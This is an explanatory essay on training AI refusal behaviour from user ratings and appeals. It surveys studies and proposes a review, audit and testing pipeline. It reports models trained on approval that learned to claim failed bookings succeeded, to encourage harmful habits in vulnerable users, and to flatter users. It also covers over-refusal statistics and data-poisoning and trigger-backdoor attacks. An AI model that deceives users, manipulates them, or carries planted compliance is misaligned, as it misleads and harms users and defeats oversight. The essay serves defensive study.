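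On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from the site. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand to train a classifier that separates refusals on ethical grounds from technical ones, such as having no access to live prices. The classifier labelled 88% of the test responses correctly.

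| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Ethical refusal, flagged prompt | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Ethical refusal, unflagged prompt | 1,859 | 7% | 55% | 38% |

Ethical refusals beat ordinary answers only 4% of the time. Pasch found that refusing on ethical grounds lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, after adjusting for the models involved and the length and wording of their responses.

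Voters were right to reject some of these refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags prompts about subjects such as violence or illegal activity, didn't flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Many of those were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals did better when the tool had flagged the prompt, but they still lost more than three times as often as they won. The tool doesn't apply any company's full rules, so a flag doesn't prove that the refusal was right. Still, most of the correct refusals were probably responses to flagged prompts, and voters disliked those too.

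A reward model trained on these votes would score refusing below complying in both groups of prompts. If we ignore ties, 51 losses for every 8 wins corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score about 1.9 points lower for refusing. On flagged prompts the gap is smaller but still more than one point. A chatbot trained to maximise these scores would therefore refuse less often, even where it should refuse.

Arena voters chose to visit a site for testing models and may be less patient with refusals than other people. Their votes also don't record what they disliked about a refusal. Longer refusals did better, which suggests that some voters disliked curt replies as well as the decision to refuse.

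Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the feedback that people volunteer during a conversation, such as praise or a rephrased request. They used two public collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat. From each they took 1,000 user messages that led to praise, 1,000 that led to negative feedback and 1,000 chosen at random, and measured how toxic they were. In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests instead of refusing them. In LMSYS, many users were trying to get around the safeguards and used praise to encourage the model to go further.

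This is weaker evidence than Pasch's. Liu and colleagues give no figure for the difference in toxicity and no count of the praised violations. They also used an AI model to find the feedback, and in a test on fully annotated conversations it correctly sorted only 55% of user messages into praise, negative feedback or neither.

Refusals made up less than 3% of the responses in every group, at about 2.5% in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat. They were about as common before praise as before negative feedback. That seems to conflict with the Arena votes, but an Arena voter can see the other model's answer, while an ordinary user sees only the refusal and may leave. Refusals are rare in both studies, so most feedback is about something else. Every example in a collection of appeals is about a refusal, so a bias towards compliance would affect all of them.

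Training on praise and complaints didn't reliably make models better either. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, using KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. On WildBench, a test of demanding real requests, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Mistral's score hardly changed with LMSYS feedback but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat feedback. These scores measure general quality, not changes in refusals.

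### What models learn from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small, already safety-trained model, on ratings from its latest conversations. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

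In another setting, users talked to the model as if it were a therapist, and some wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. Only 2% of these users rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise them from their character descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Averaging over all users would have mostly hidden the problem. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

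Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour declined only a little, though the model's scores on standard tests improved. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was under control. The experiment shows that a model can learn to break rules for a small group without anyone intending it, but not how often this happens in real products, because the users were simulated and the models are now old.

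OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

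The ratings may not have been the only cause, since OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without the ratings.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a trial liked it. The trial's measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model, and if ratings reward flattery in training, they will also reward it in a test. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy at the time.

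OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help with flattery, which people may come to regret. It would help less with refusals, because someone who gets working attack code could stay satisfied with it for years.

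### When users thank a model for failing

Users can also mislead a model by being polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations in which a small model (0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) worked on tasks during the day and trained at night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most runs lasted between two weeks and a year, and the judge varied between runs.

Most runs used a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. When the judge was given the true outcome, the model's average score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Other runs used a second small model to judge from the user's reaction. One version of this judge wrongly counted polite goodbyes as approval, such as thanks for trying after the model had bought nothing. In three of the five runs with this version,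 the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its score fell to 0–3 and never recovered.

Kongsilp then built a judge that ignored the user's reaction unless it contained a clear verdict. Four of the five runs with this judge scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when the judge had access to the outcome. By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined.

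Across 97 of the two-week runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. A value of −1 would mean that ranking the runs by share of failures exactly reversed their ranking by score. Kongsilp points out that part of the relationship is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Without the runs whose judge knew the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61.

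The first night gives better evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that learned from a separate judge of users' reactions, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 0–3. Among the other 13, the lowest score was 28, apart from one run that never learned anything and scored 6. However, these models mostly learned to complete a purchase, so a collapse meant they stopped buying. A larger model with a subtler task might be less fragile.

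Kongsilp also tested a customer-service agent that changed bookings and orders for simulated customers. The customers could read the conversation but couldn't see the database, so they often thanked the agent even when it had charged the wrong card or missed part of the request. The judge interpreted these thanks correctly, but the agent had failed the task in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted as lessons.

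After 30 days, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4% in the runs that learned from customers' reactions, and to 13% in those that learned only from true successes. With three runs of each kind, that gap could be chance. The difference was clear only on airline tasks, where the models that learned from customers' reactions solved 2% and those that learned from true successes solved 35%.

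A better reader of reactions couldn't have solved this, because the customers didn't know that the agent had failed. Information theory has a general result to this effect. Let $H$ be whether the model did the right thing, $K$ what the user knows and $F$ the user's feedback. If $H$ can affect the feedback only through what the user knows, then

$$I(H;F) \le I(H;K)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The feedback can't reveal more about $H$ than the user knew.

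The television owner who gets help with the firmware can tell whether the adverts disappeared. They don't know how many other people send the same request to break into someone else's television, or how much damage they cause. So the owner's thanks are good evidence that the answer worked, but almost no evidence about whether the model should have given it. The owner does know some things the company doesn't, such as what they meant to do, so a complaint can still be a good reason to look at a case.

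Kongsilp recommends trusting users' verdicts only where users can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where available. A model might also learn from later events, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking, but Kongsilp hasn't tested this. The later effects of harmful answers mostly fall on strangers, and the company may never hear of them.

### Poisoning by an ordinary user

Feedback poisoning means deliberately giving false feedback so that a model trained on it changes as the attacker wants. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what an attacker could do just by writing prompts and rating the replies, as any user can. Such an attacker can't write the replies or edit the training data. The researchers tried to make a model accept an invented animal as real, repeat fake financial news, and write code with a known security flaw.

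Their main experiments used Zephyr 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and they checked the results on another model of about the same size. In the standard set-up, the model trained on 2,000 examples, 10% of which were poisoned. For comparison, the researchers also tested an attacker who could insert examples directly into the training data. The table shows how often the trained model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

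| Target | Attacker's access | Before training | Choice of two answers | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Training data | 5% | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal | Prompts and ratings | 5% | 51–65% | No clear effect |
| Fake financial news | Prompts and ratings | 34% | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | Prompts and ratings | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

An attacker with access to the training data could make the model state the falsehood in its own words. An ordinary user could shift the model's choice between two prepared answers, but on open questions about the animal or the news, the model reverted to what it had learned earlier. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, the model repeated the falsehood in only 16% of open answers.

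The insecure code is more worrying, because it appeared in 60% of open answers after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact. If they are right, refusals could be vulnerable too, since a model that refuses a request can often fulfil it. This is a guess, though, because the researchers didn't try to change what a model refuses.

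The model's general abilities hardly changed in any of these tests, so a developer who checked only those abilities would not have noticed the attack. The researchers repeated the attack with DPO, which trains on pairs of responses. They call the effects comparable, but their reported figures are much lower: 11% for the choice between two answers and 5% for open questions.

### Why more honest data may not help

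A small number of false ratings can affect a model even when honest ones far outnumber them. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples of the fake news into 10,000 clean examples, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoned examples.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked for every size of model, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

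In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples in which the model complied with harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of these examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary test of refusals would have missed the change. The attacker in this experiment wrote the harmful answers, which a user who can only rate replies can't do.

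Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened another of the planted behaviours.

Hillel and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why dilution works so badly. The poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most of the honest ones concern other subjects and don't counteract them. If 100 false appeals teach a model to help people break into televisions, only examples about similar requests would correct it, so adding 10,000 honest appeals about poems and medical questions won't help.

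An attacker who can choose which labels to corrupt may need very few. *SAFER* (2025) reports an experiment on reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, in which researchers used features from inside a reward model to choose between 0.5% and 5% of the preference labels to reverse. This substantially damaged the models' ability to judge safety but left their judgments of ordinary chat intact. An outside user couldn't choose labels this way, but a dishonest contractor with access to the data might.

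### Limits on influence

Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, and commercial systems may have some that outsiders can't see. One obvious defence is to limit how much each account can contribute. Because the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data, the limit should be a fixed number of examples, not a percentage. A cap of 1% of the data per account would allow 100 examples in a set of 10,000, about as many as Hillel and colleagues needed for the fake news, and more as the dataset grew.

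A company could instead accept at most one label per account for each group of similar requests. An attacker who wanted 100 labels about televisions would then need 100 accounts. This makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it, since people can open or buy accounts. The limit has the most effect on users who would otherwise do this casually.

The company can also limit the total weight of each group of appeals. Suppose all appeals about television firmware together may count for at most 20 training examples, and one attacker sent 95 of 100 such appeals. Each appeal then gets a weight of 0.2, so the attacker's appeals count for 19 examples and the honest ones for 1. This reduces the group's influence on the rest of the model, but the attacker still outweighs honest users within the group. If the 95 false appeals came from only three accounts, allowing one label per account would leave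 three false labels against five honest ones, so the two limits work best together.

If a new classifier starts to block thousands of harmless requests, the appeals about it will all look alike, and the limit on their group will slow the correction. The company should treat a group that reaches its limit as a reason to look for a fault in the classifier or the rule. It also has to decide which requests are similar, and an attacker may word appeals so that they fall into different groups.

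None of these studies tested limits per account or per group, and none establishes a safe number. The thresholds of 100 and 250 come from particular models and targets, and a different attack might need fewer.

The closest thing to a guarantee is a mathematical one. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a model in rounds, each based on the preferences of many users. If an attacker controls up to $m$ of the $s$ preferences in each of $b$ rounds, the probability that the final model changes at all is at most

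$$\frac{(2m+1)\,b}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}$$

With a million preferences per round and 100 rounds, one false preference per round gives a limit of about 12%, and ten give a limit of 84%. With 13 or more, the formula gives a result above 100%, so there is no guarantee. With 10 rounds, the limit for ten false preferences per round drops to about 8%.

More honest users help here, unlike in the experiments above, but four times as many only halve the limit. The result counts any change to the model, including harmless ones, so the real danger may be much smaller than the formula suggests. But it applies only to this method, so a company that trains on appeals with DPO or KTO can't rely on it. It is also a proof about the method's robustness, with no test against real attackers.

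### Detecting coordination

An attacker has to use many accounts to get around per-account limits, and this can leave traces. The accounts may be new, share a payment card, send similar text, or appeal within the same hour. A company can search for such clusters before it trains on the appeals.

But honest people also act together. Users discussing Claude's refusals on Reddit would have produced similar complaints at about the same time. Vigilia Tech's disputes about racist abuse on Instagram were also coordinated, and it had won every one that was reviewed. A company that discarded every coordinated complaint would lose some of its best evidence. It would also let attackers suppress honest appeals by sending copies of them from suspicious accounts.

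Coordination is a better reason for the company to count appeals differently than to reject them. The same post may have prompted all hundred appeals in a campaign, so they aren't independent signs of a mistake. Reviewers can decide a random sample on the merits, and the company can treat the campaign as one piece of evidence about the rule. Each person should still get an answer to their own appeal.

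A careful attacker can vary the wording, spread the appeals over months and use old accounts. None of the poisoning studies here included attempts to detect coordinated accounts, so it is unknown how many such campaigns a company would catch.

### Waiting before training

A company can also hold decided appeals for a few weeks before training on them. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the false examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. A delay gives the defender more time to inspect the data. An appeal that looks ordinary when it arrives may look suspicious after 80 similar ones, and the company may learn in the meantime that an account was stolen or a receipt was forged.

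The delay helps only if somebody uses it to check the data. It wouldn't have prevented the trouble with GPT-4o, because those ratings were presumably sincere and would have looked the same a month later. During the delay, honest users also keep running into the same false refusals, and a rule may change before the labels reach the model. The company can reduce the harm to users by granting the remedy at once and delaying only the training. None of these studies tested the delay or the limits on influence, though both are reasonable ideas.

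### Taking the label from the reviewer

The most important protection is to let users decide which refusals come up for review but not how they are labeled. A thumbs-down or an appeal would only request a review, and the reviewer would label the case by applying the rule. An attacker who files 100 false appeals would still have to mislead the reviewers to corrupt the labels.

A reviewer is also harder for the model to exploit than a user. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, whereas a conversation contains many clues about the user. The model can still learn to exploit weaknesses that annotators have in common, but it can't pick out the few who are easy to manipulate. Williams and colleagues infer this from how the two kinds of training work, and their experiments didn't compare users with paid annotators.

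One study tested an AI judge that could veto conversations before the model trained on them. It tried several versions of the judge, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. The judge often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking experiment, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to detect.

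Most versions discarded the vetoed conversations, while one trained the model on them as examples of bad behaviour. In every version, the conversations the judge let through kept the users' ratings. An appeal reviewer who supplies the label has more control. Kongsilp's runs with a judge that knew the true outcome show what perfect labels could achieve. In the simulated shop, the score in the only year-long run of this kind stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks. Five runs in which the model judged its own work after hearing the user's reaction ended the year with an average score of 5. A human reviewer falls somewhere between these two kinds of judge, since reviewers don't always know the right answer.

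Users influence which subjects the model learns about even when the labels are perfect. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, about three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, because the small models succeeded at those most often. The larger model improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which it never practised. The test had only three runs and no comparison with a model that didn't train, so the uneven lessons may not be the cause.

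An attacker could try to exploit this training using only valid appeals. Suppose someone files 1,000 valid appeals about reading television firmware. Every label is correct, but after training on 1,000 examples in which helping with firmware was right, the model may also start helping people look for security flaws. Limiting the combined weight of these appeals in training would reduce this risk, as would adding similar requests that the model should refuse.

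Appeals reveal little about harmful compliance, so reviewers should also look at some answers that users liked. If Liu and colleagues are right that users tend to praise models for answering improper requests, a sample of praised answers to risky prompts would be a good place to find cases that appeals miss. Reviewers could then label some of those answers as mistakes, using the user's approval to choose which answers to review but not as the label.

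## From a decided appeal to a change in refusal behaviour

A company that wants to learn from appeals has to follow several steps in order, and most of the work comes before training. The table follows a hypothetical month of 100,000 refusals through ten steps and gives the support for each step. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

| Step | In the invented month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
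| 1. Record the case | Users appeal 2,000 refusals, counting repeat appeals once | Proposal, partly from Agarwal and colleagues |
| 2. Settle the remedy | 300 users win | Existing practice for account bans |
| 3. Sort overturns by kind | 150 are merits overturns | Reasoning about labels; effect on training untested |
| 4. Confirm them | A blind second reviewer agrees with 135 | Probability theory, if reviewers err independently |
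| 5. Limit their influence | The 135 labels count as 115 | Experiments show the danger; the limits are untested |
| 6. Add cases nobody appealed | Reviewers find 80 mistakes in 1,000 random refusals | Standard sampling theory |
| 7. Choose what to change | A rule, a classifier or the model | Judgment, with one documented case |
| 8. Test | Harmful and harmless requests | Published practice at Anthropic |
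| 9. Release in stages | 5% of users first | Proposal |
| 10. Watch | A new audit every month | Sampling theory for the estimates; the schedule is a proposal |

### From 2,000 appeals to 135 labels

The record should contain everything the model or classifier read, including files and search results. It should also contain the source of the refusal, any evidence the user added on appeal, and each reviewer's decision with a reason. Agarwal and colleagues ask for the model and policy versions at both the original decision and the review. They also warn about logs that list restored content without the reason it was restored. Such a log can mix successful appeals with content that came back because the company withdrew a faulty classifier. An AI company that lifted 5,000 blocks by withdrawing a classifier might later count them all as successful appeals.

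The company should decide the remedy first and tell the user at once. All 300 users who won their appeals get their answer or their access, whatever the company later does with the data. Users should also be able to keep their conversations out of training without giving up their appeal.

A reviewer then sorts the 300 overturns. In 60 cases the user explained something new, in 40 the company verified the user's identity, in 30 the rule had changed, and in 20 the company gave in out of goodwill. The other 150 are merits overturns. A second reviewer agrees with 135 of these, and the company holds back the other 15 as disputed. Two reviewers may not be enough where a harmful answer would be far worse than a false refusal.

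Forty of the 135 confirmed appeals concern television firmware. The company caps that group at 20 examples, so each of the 40 gets a weight of one half and the 135 labels count as 115.

### Auditing refusals at random

The confirmed appeals show that at least 135 refusals were wrong, assuming the reviewers were right. To estimate the total, the company draws 1,000 of the 100,000 refusals at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and two reviewers judge each one. They find 80 wrong. Each refusal had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so the estimated total is 80 × 100 = 8,000 wrong refusals, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6,300 to 9,700.

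A company may want to look harder at some subjects. Suppose 20,000 of the refusals concern cybersecurity, and the company draws 500 of those and 500 of the other 80,000. A cybersecurity refusal then has a 1 in 40 chance of selection, and any other refusal has a 1 in 160 chance. If reviewers find 80 wrong in the first group and 30 in the second, the raw error rate is 11%. That is too high, because the sample contains too many cybersecurity cases. The remedy is to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection:

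$$\hat F = \sum_i \frac{y_i}{q_i} = 80 \times 40 + 30 \times 160 = 8{,}000$$

Here $\hat F$ is the estimated number of wrong refusals, $y_i$ is 1 if refusal $i$ in the sample was wrong and 0 if it was right, and $q_i$ is its chance of selection. A refusal with a 1 in 40 chance of selection counts 40 times when it is selected, so on average it counts once. The statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published this kind of weighting in 1952.

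The company can't correct its appeals in the same way, because it doesn't know how likely each user was to appeal. Some users would never appeal, and weighting the appeals can't recover their cases.

The confidence interval covers only sampling error. If the reviewers wrongly marked 3% of the correct refusals as mistakes, roughly 28 of the 80 refusals they marked would actually be correct, and the true total of wrong refusals would be nearer 5,200. If the reviewers misread the rule in the same way as the people who trained the system, they might miss wrong refusals, and the estimate would be too low.

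### What the appeals missed

The next table divides the mistakes from the first audit by subject and compares them with the confirmed appeals. The subject totals are rough because they depend on so few cases.

| Subject | Wrong refusals in the audit | Estimated total | Confirmed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 32 | 3,200 | 108 |
| Health | 36 | 3,600 | 9 |
| Everything else | 12 | 1,200 | 18 |

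About one in 30 wrong cybersecurity refusals led to a confirmed appeal, compared with one in 400 for health. A security researcher may have paid work that depends on the answer, while someone asking about a blood test probably closes the window. If the developer trained on confirmed appeals alone, the model would get 12 cybersecurity examples for every health example, even though it wrongly refuses more health requests. It would probably become more permissive mainly in cybersecurity, where a wrong answer can do a lot of damage.

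The developer can add audited refusals to the training data, but has to hold some back for testing. Splitting the audited refusals at random before training would put about 40 wrong refusals in each half.

### Reviewing answers as well as refusals

Training on wrong refusals, whether they come from appeals or audits, makes the model help more. To find the opposite mistakes, the company has to review requests that the system answered. Suppose it answered 9.9 million that month. Nearly all were harmless, so a random sample of 1,000 might well contain no harmful answers. Reviewers are more likely to find some among the 100,000 answered requests that the classifiers scored just below the cut-off for blocking. Suppose they read 1,000 of these and find six that the system should have refused. That implies about 600 in the whole group, with a 95% interval of roughly 220 to 1,300.

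If a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a false refusal, the 600 harmful answers do as much damage as 30,000 false refusals would, almost four times the damage from the 8,000 false refusals. A company that reviewed only refusals would conclude that its system was too strict, although its harmful answers were doing more damage.

The two samples should cover the same period, subjects and versions of the system. Reviewers should get them mixed together and decide what the system should have done without knowing what it did. Otherwise, reviewers who spend all day reading refusals may come to expect a certain kind of mistake.

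Reviewers also need to sample the other 9.8 million answers. If they read 1,000 and find nothing harmful, as many as 29,000 of the 9.8 million could still be harmful, because at a rate of 0.3%, one sample of that size in 20 would contain no harmful answers. An AI grader can read far more. Anthropic used one to pick out purely defensive sessions from a sample of cybersecurity traffic. People would still have to check a random selection of the grader's verdicts, including those where it found nothing wrong.

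### Rules, thresholds, training data and weights

The company can now choose what to change.

| Change | When it fits | Risk | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Reviewers apply the rule correctly but it gives bad results, or they can't agree what it means | Allows requests that turn out to be dangerous | Restore the old text and relabel the affected examples |
| Classifier's threshold | The classifier ranks requests well but blocks too many | Lets more harmful requests through | Reset one number |
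| Classifier's training data | The classifier gives harmless requests high scores | Misses harmful requests that resemble the new examples | Switch back to the old classifier |
| Model's weights | The model itself refuses | Changes answers to unrelated requests | Restore an older model and lose its other improvements |

If one classifier caused nearly all the wrong health refusals, the developer could fix up to 3,600 mistakes by retraining it, without changing the model.

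Raising a threshold and retraining a classifier can look identical from outside. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless biology requests.

| | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 980 | 10,000 |
| Old classifier, higher threshold | 900 | 1,500 |
| Retrained classifier | 980 | 1,500 |

Both changes cut mistaken blocks by 85%, but the higher threshold lets through 100 harmful requests instead of 20. Someone who knew only the 85% figure couldn't tell which change the company had made.

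### Anthropic's biology update

Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier cut fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology questions at launch because refining the safeguards first would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

The update changed the classifier's written rules and its training data, and Anthropic mentions no change to Fable 5's weights. Anthropic's diagram also shows the blocking boundary moving into what used to be the safety margin, so some of the improvement may come from a narrower margin rather than a more accurate classifier. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better classification and doesn't say how much each factor contributed.

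User reports may have contributed to this update, but the announcement mentions user feedback only when asking for more. Anthropic's help page invites users to report mistaken blocks, but it doesn't link any of those reports to the update either.

Anthropic says the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't give the share of such requests that got through before or after the change. That share can't be inferred from the 85% figure, because any harmful requests the new classifier missed would also have reduced the number of fallbacks and made the update look more successful.

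Anthropic repeated the figure in September, this time applying it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That would be a better measure of false refusals, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it is a separate result or a new description of the old one.

The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic retrained in June after the Amazon report flagged more harmless requests than before. Evidence about missed attacks can make a system too strict, just as appeals can make it too permissive.

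### Competing rewards

If the model itself refuses, the developer may have to retrain it. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, work with models that write out their reasoning before answering. They argue that these models often refuse ambiguous requests because they never think through what a harmful reading would involve. Their method, SEAR, scores the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ separately on harmful prompts:

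$$r_h(z) = \min\big(m(z),\,0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - m(y)$$

Here $m$ is a harmfulness score between 0 and 1 from an automated moderation tool. The model earns more reward when its reasoning is harmful, up to a cap of 0.3, and when its answer is safe. On harmless prompts, it earns a reward for being helpful. This is meant to teach the model to explore the harmful reading and then abandon it before answering. In versions where the reasoning and the answer shared a single reward, the harmful reasoning either grew unchecked or faded.

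Kim and Kumar trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They tested it on disguised harmful requests and on harmless requests that look harmful. It got a combined score of 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a version rewarded only for the final answer and 0.909 for an earlier model with 7 billion parameters. If $s$ is the share of attacks the model resisted and $c$ the share of harmless requests it answered, the score is

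$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+c^2}{2}}$$

This score is a poor basis for a release decision because a model that refused everything would score 0.71, and for a given average of $s$ and $c$, the score is higher when they are further apart. A company should check each rate separately.

SEAR's answers also stayed somewhat safer when the researchers planted harmful reasoning at the start of the response. On one test, SEAR had a safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the version rewarded only for the answer. But SEAR's reasoning is harmful by design, so a company would have to keep it away from users and would find it harder to use alarming reasoning as a warning sign.

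### Contrastive refinement

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain false refusals by how training on one prompt affects others. When a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt $x$, its probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a measure of their similarity:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x',x)$$

$K$ is large when changes to the model's weights affect its responses to both prompts similarly. Lu and colleagues found that $K$ was large between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". Training the model to refuse harmful prompts therefore also makes it more likely to refuse these harmless ones.

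Their method, DCR, adds a stage before safety training. In that stage, they adjusted the model's internal representations to move 250 harmless prompts that look harmful away from 500 harmful ones. Then they trained the model in the usual way to refuse harmful prompts. The table compares DCR with ordinary safety training, and with a version that simply added harmless-looking prompts to the training data. The harmless test prompts come from OR-Bench, which wasn't part of the training data.

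| Model | Result | Ordinary training | Prompts added | DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Harmless prompts answered | 72% | 69% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Safe responses to harmful prompts | 72% | 77% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless prompts answered | 34% | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safe responses to harmful prompts | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | Harmless prompts answered | 59% | 59% | 85% |
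| Llama 3 8B | Safe responses to harmful prompts | 93% | 91% | 91% |

Adding the prompts to ordinary training is probably how most developers would use appeals, but it led only one of the three models to answer a higher share of harmless prompts. DCR raised that share in all three, though the two larger models became one or two points less safe than with ordinary training. An AI judge also preferred their replies over those of the ordinarily trained models less than half the time. Lu and colleagues detected refusals by looking for typical refusal phrases, so they counted an evasive reply without one as an answer.

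Neither method needs a written model answer for the harmless prompts, which suits appeals because they often won't come with one. In the invented month, the 135 confirmed appeals and 40 wrong refusals from the audit would provide up to 175 harmless prompts, not far short of DCR's 250. Correct refusals of clearly harmful requests could supply the harmful prompts. But 108 of the 135 appeals concern cybersecurity, so the company would need more examples on other subjects. Neither team tested its method on appeals.

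### Tests before release

The new version should refuse fewer harmless requests without doing worse on harmful ones. The company has to decide in advance how large a loss on harmful requests it will accept. Suppose the old and new classifiers screen the same 1,000 harmful requests, and the new one misses 12 that the old one caught but catches 7 that the old one missed. That is a net loss of half a percentage point, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 points better to 1.4 points worse. The difference isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the new classifier is as good. If the limit were one point, the company would need a larger test before releasing the update, because the interval includes losses above that limit.

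The Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 reports both kinds of result for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught all the harmful examples in one test and blocked significantly fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's had. Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards blocked even fewer defensive tasks but missed some forbidden searches for flaws in compiled programs. If Anthropic had tested only the defensive tasks, Sonnet 5's safeguards would have looked better.

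Once a classifier passes every case in a test, the company needs harder tests. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that could send 400 requests, see which ones the safeguards blocked, and try another approach. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. In separate tests, one outside organisation reported 11 possible ways around the safeguards. Ten of them split a task into requests that the rules allow individually, which a test of single requests could easily miss.

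Anthropic released the model even though, without the extra safeguards, it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic reports that safety instructions on claude.ai improved the results.

The company should also test whether a model trained on appeals gives in to pressure. It could take 500 requests that the model should refuse and add things that appellants write, such as a claim of ownership, a complaint about having asked three times, or a threat to go to the press. If the model helps more often with these additions than without them, it has probably learned to give in to pressure, and the company shouldn't release it. Adding the same sentences to harmless requests shouldn't make the model refuse more often either.

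### Staged release and rollback

The company can first give the new version to a random 5% of users. Because the assignment is random, a jump in blocks or complaints among them is probably due to the update. A small group is less useful for detecting rare harm. If the old system gives about 600 harmful answers a month, 5% of users would get about 30 of them. Even if that number doubled, the company might not notice unless reviewers looked for harmful answers.

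Anthropic's biology classifier also reached users at different times. Anthropic says it updated Claude's own apps and developer platform on 6 August and would update the versions offered through Amazon, Google and Microsoft later. It doesn't present the delay as a safety measure, but such a delay can give a company time to stop the rollout if something goes wrong.

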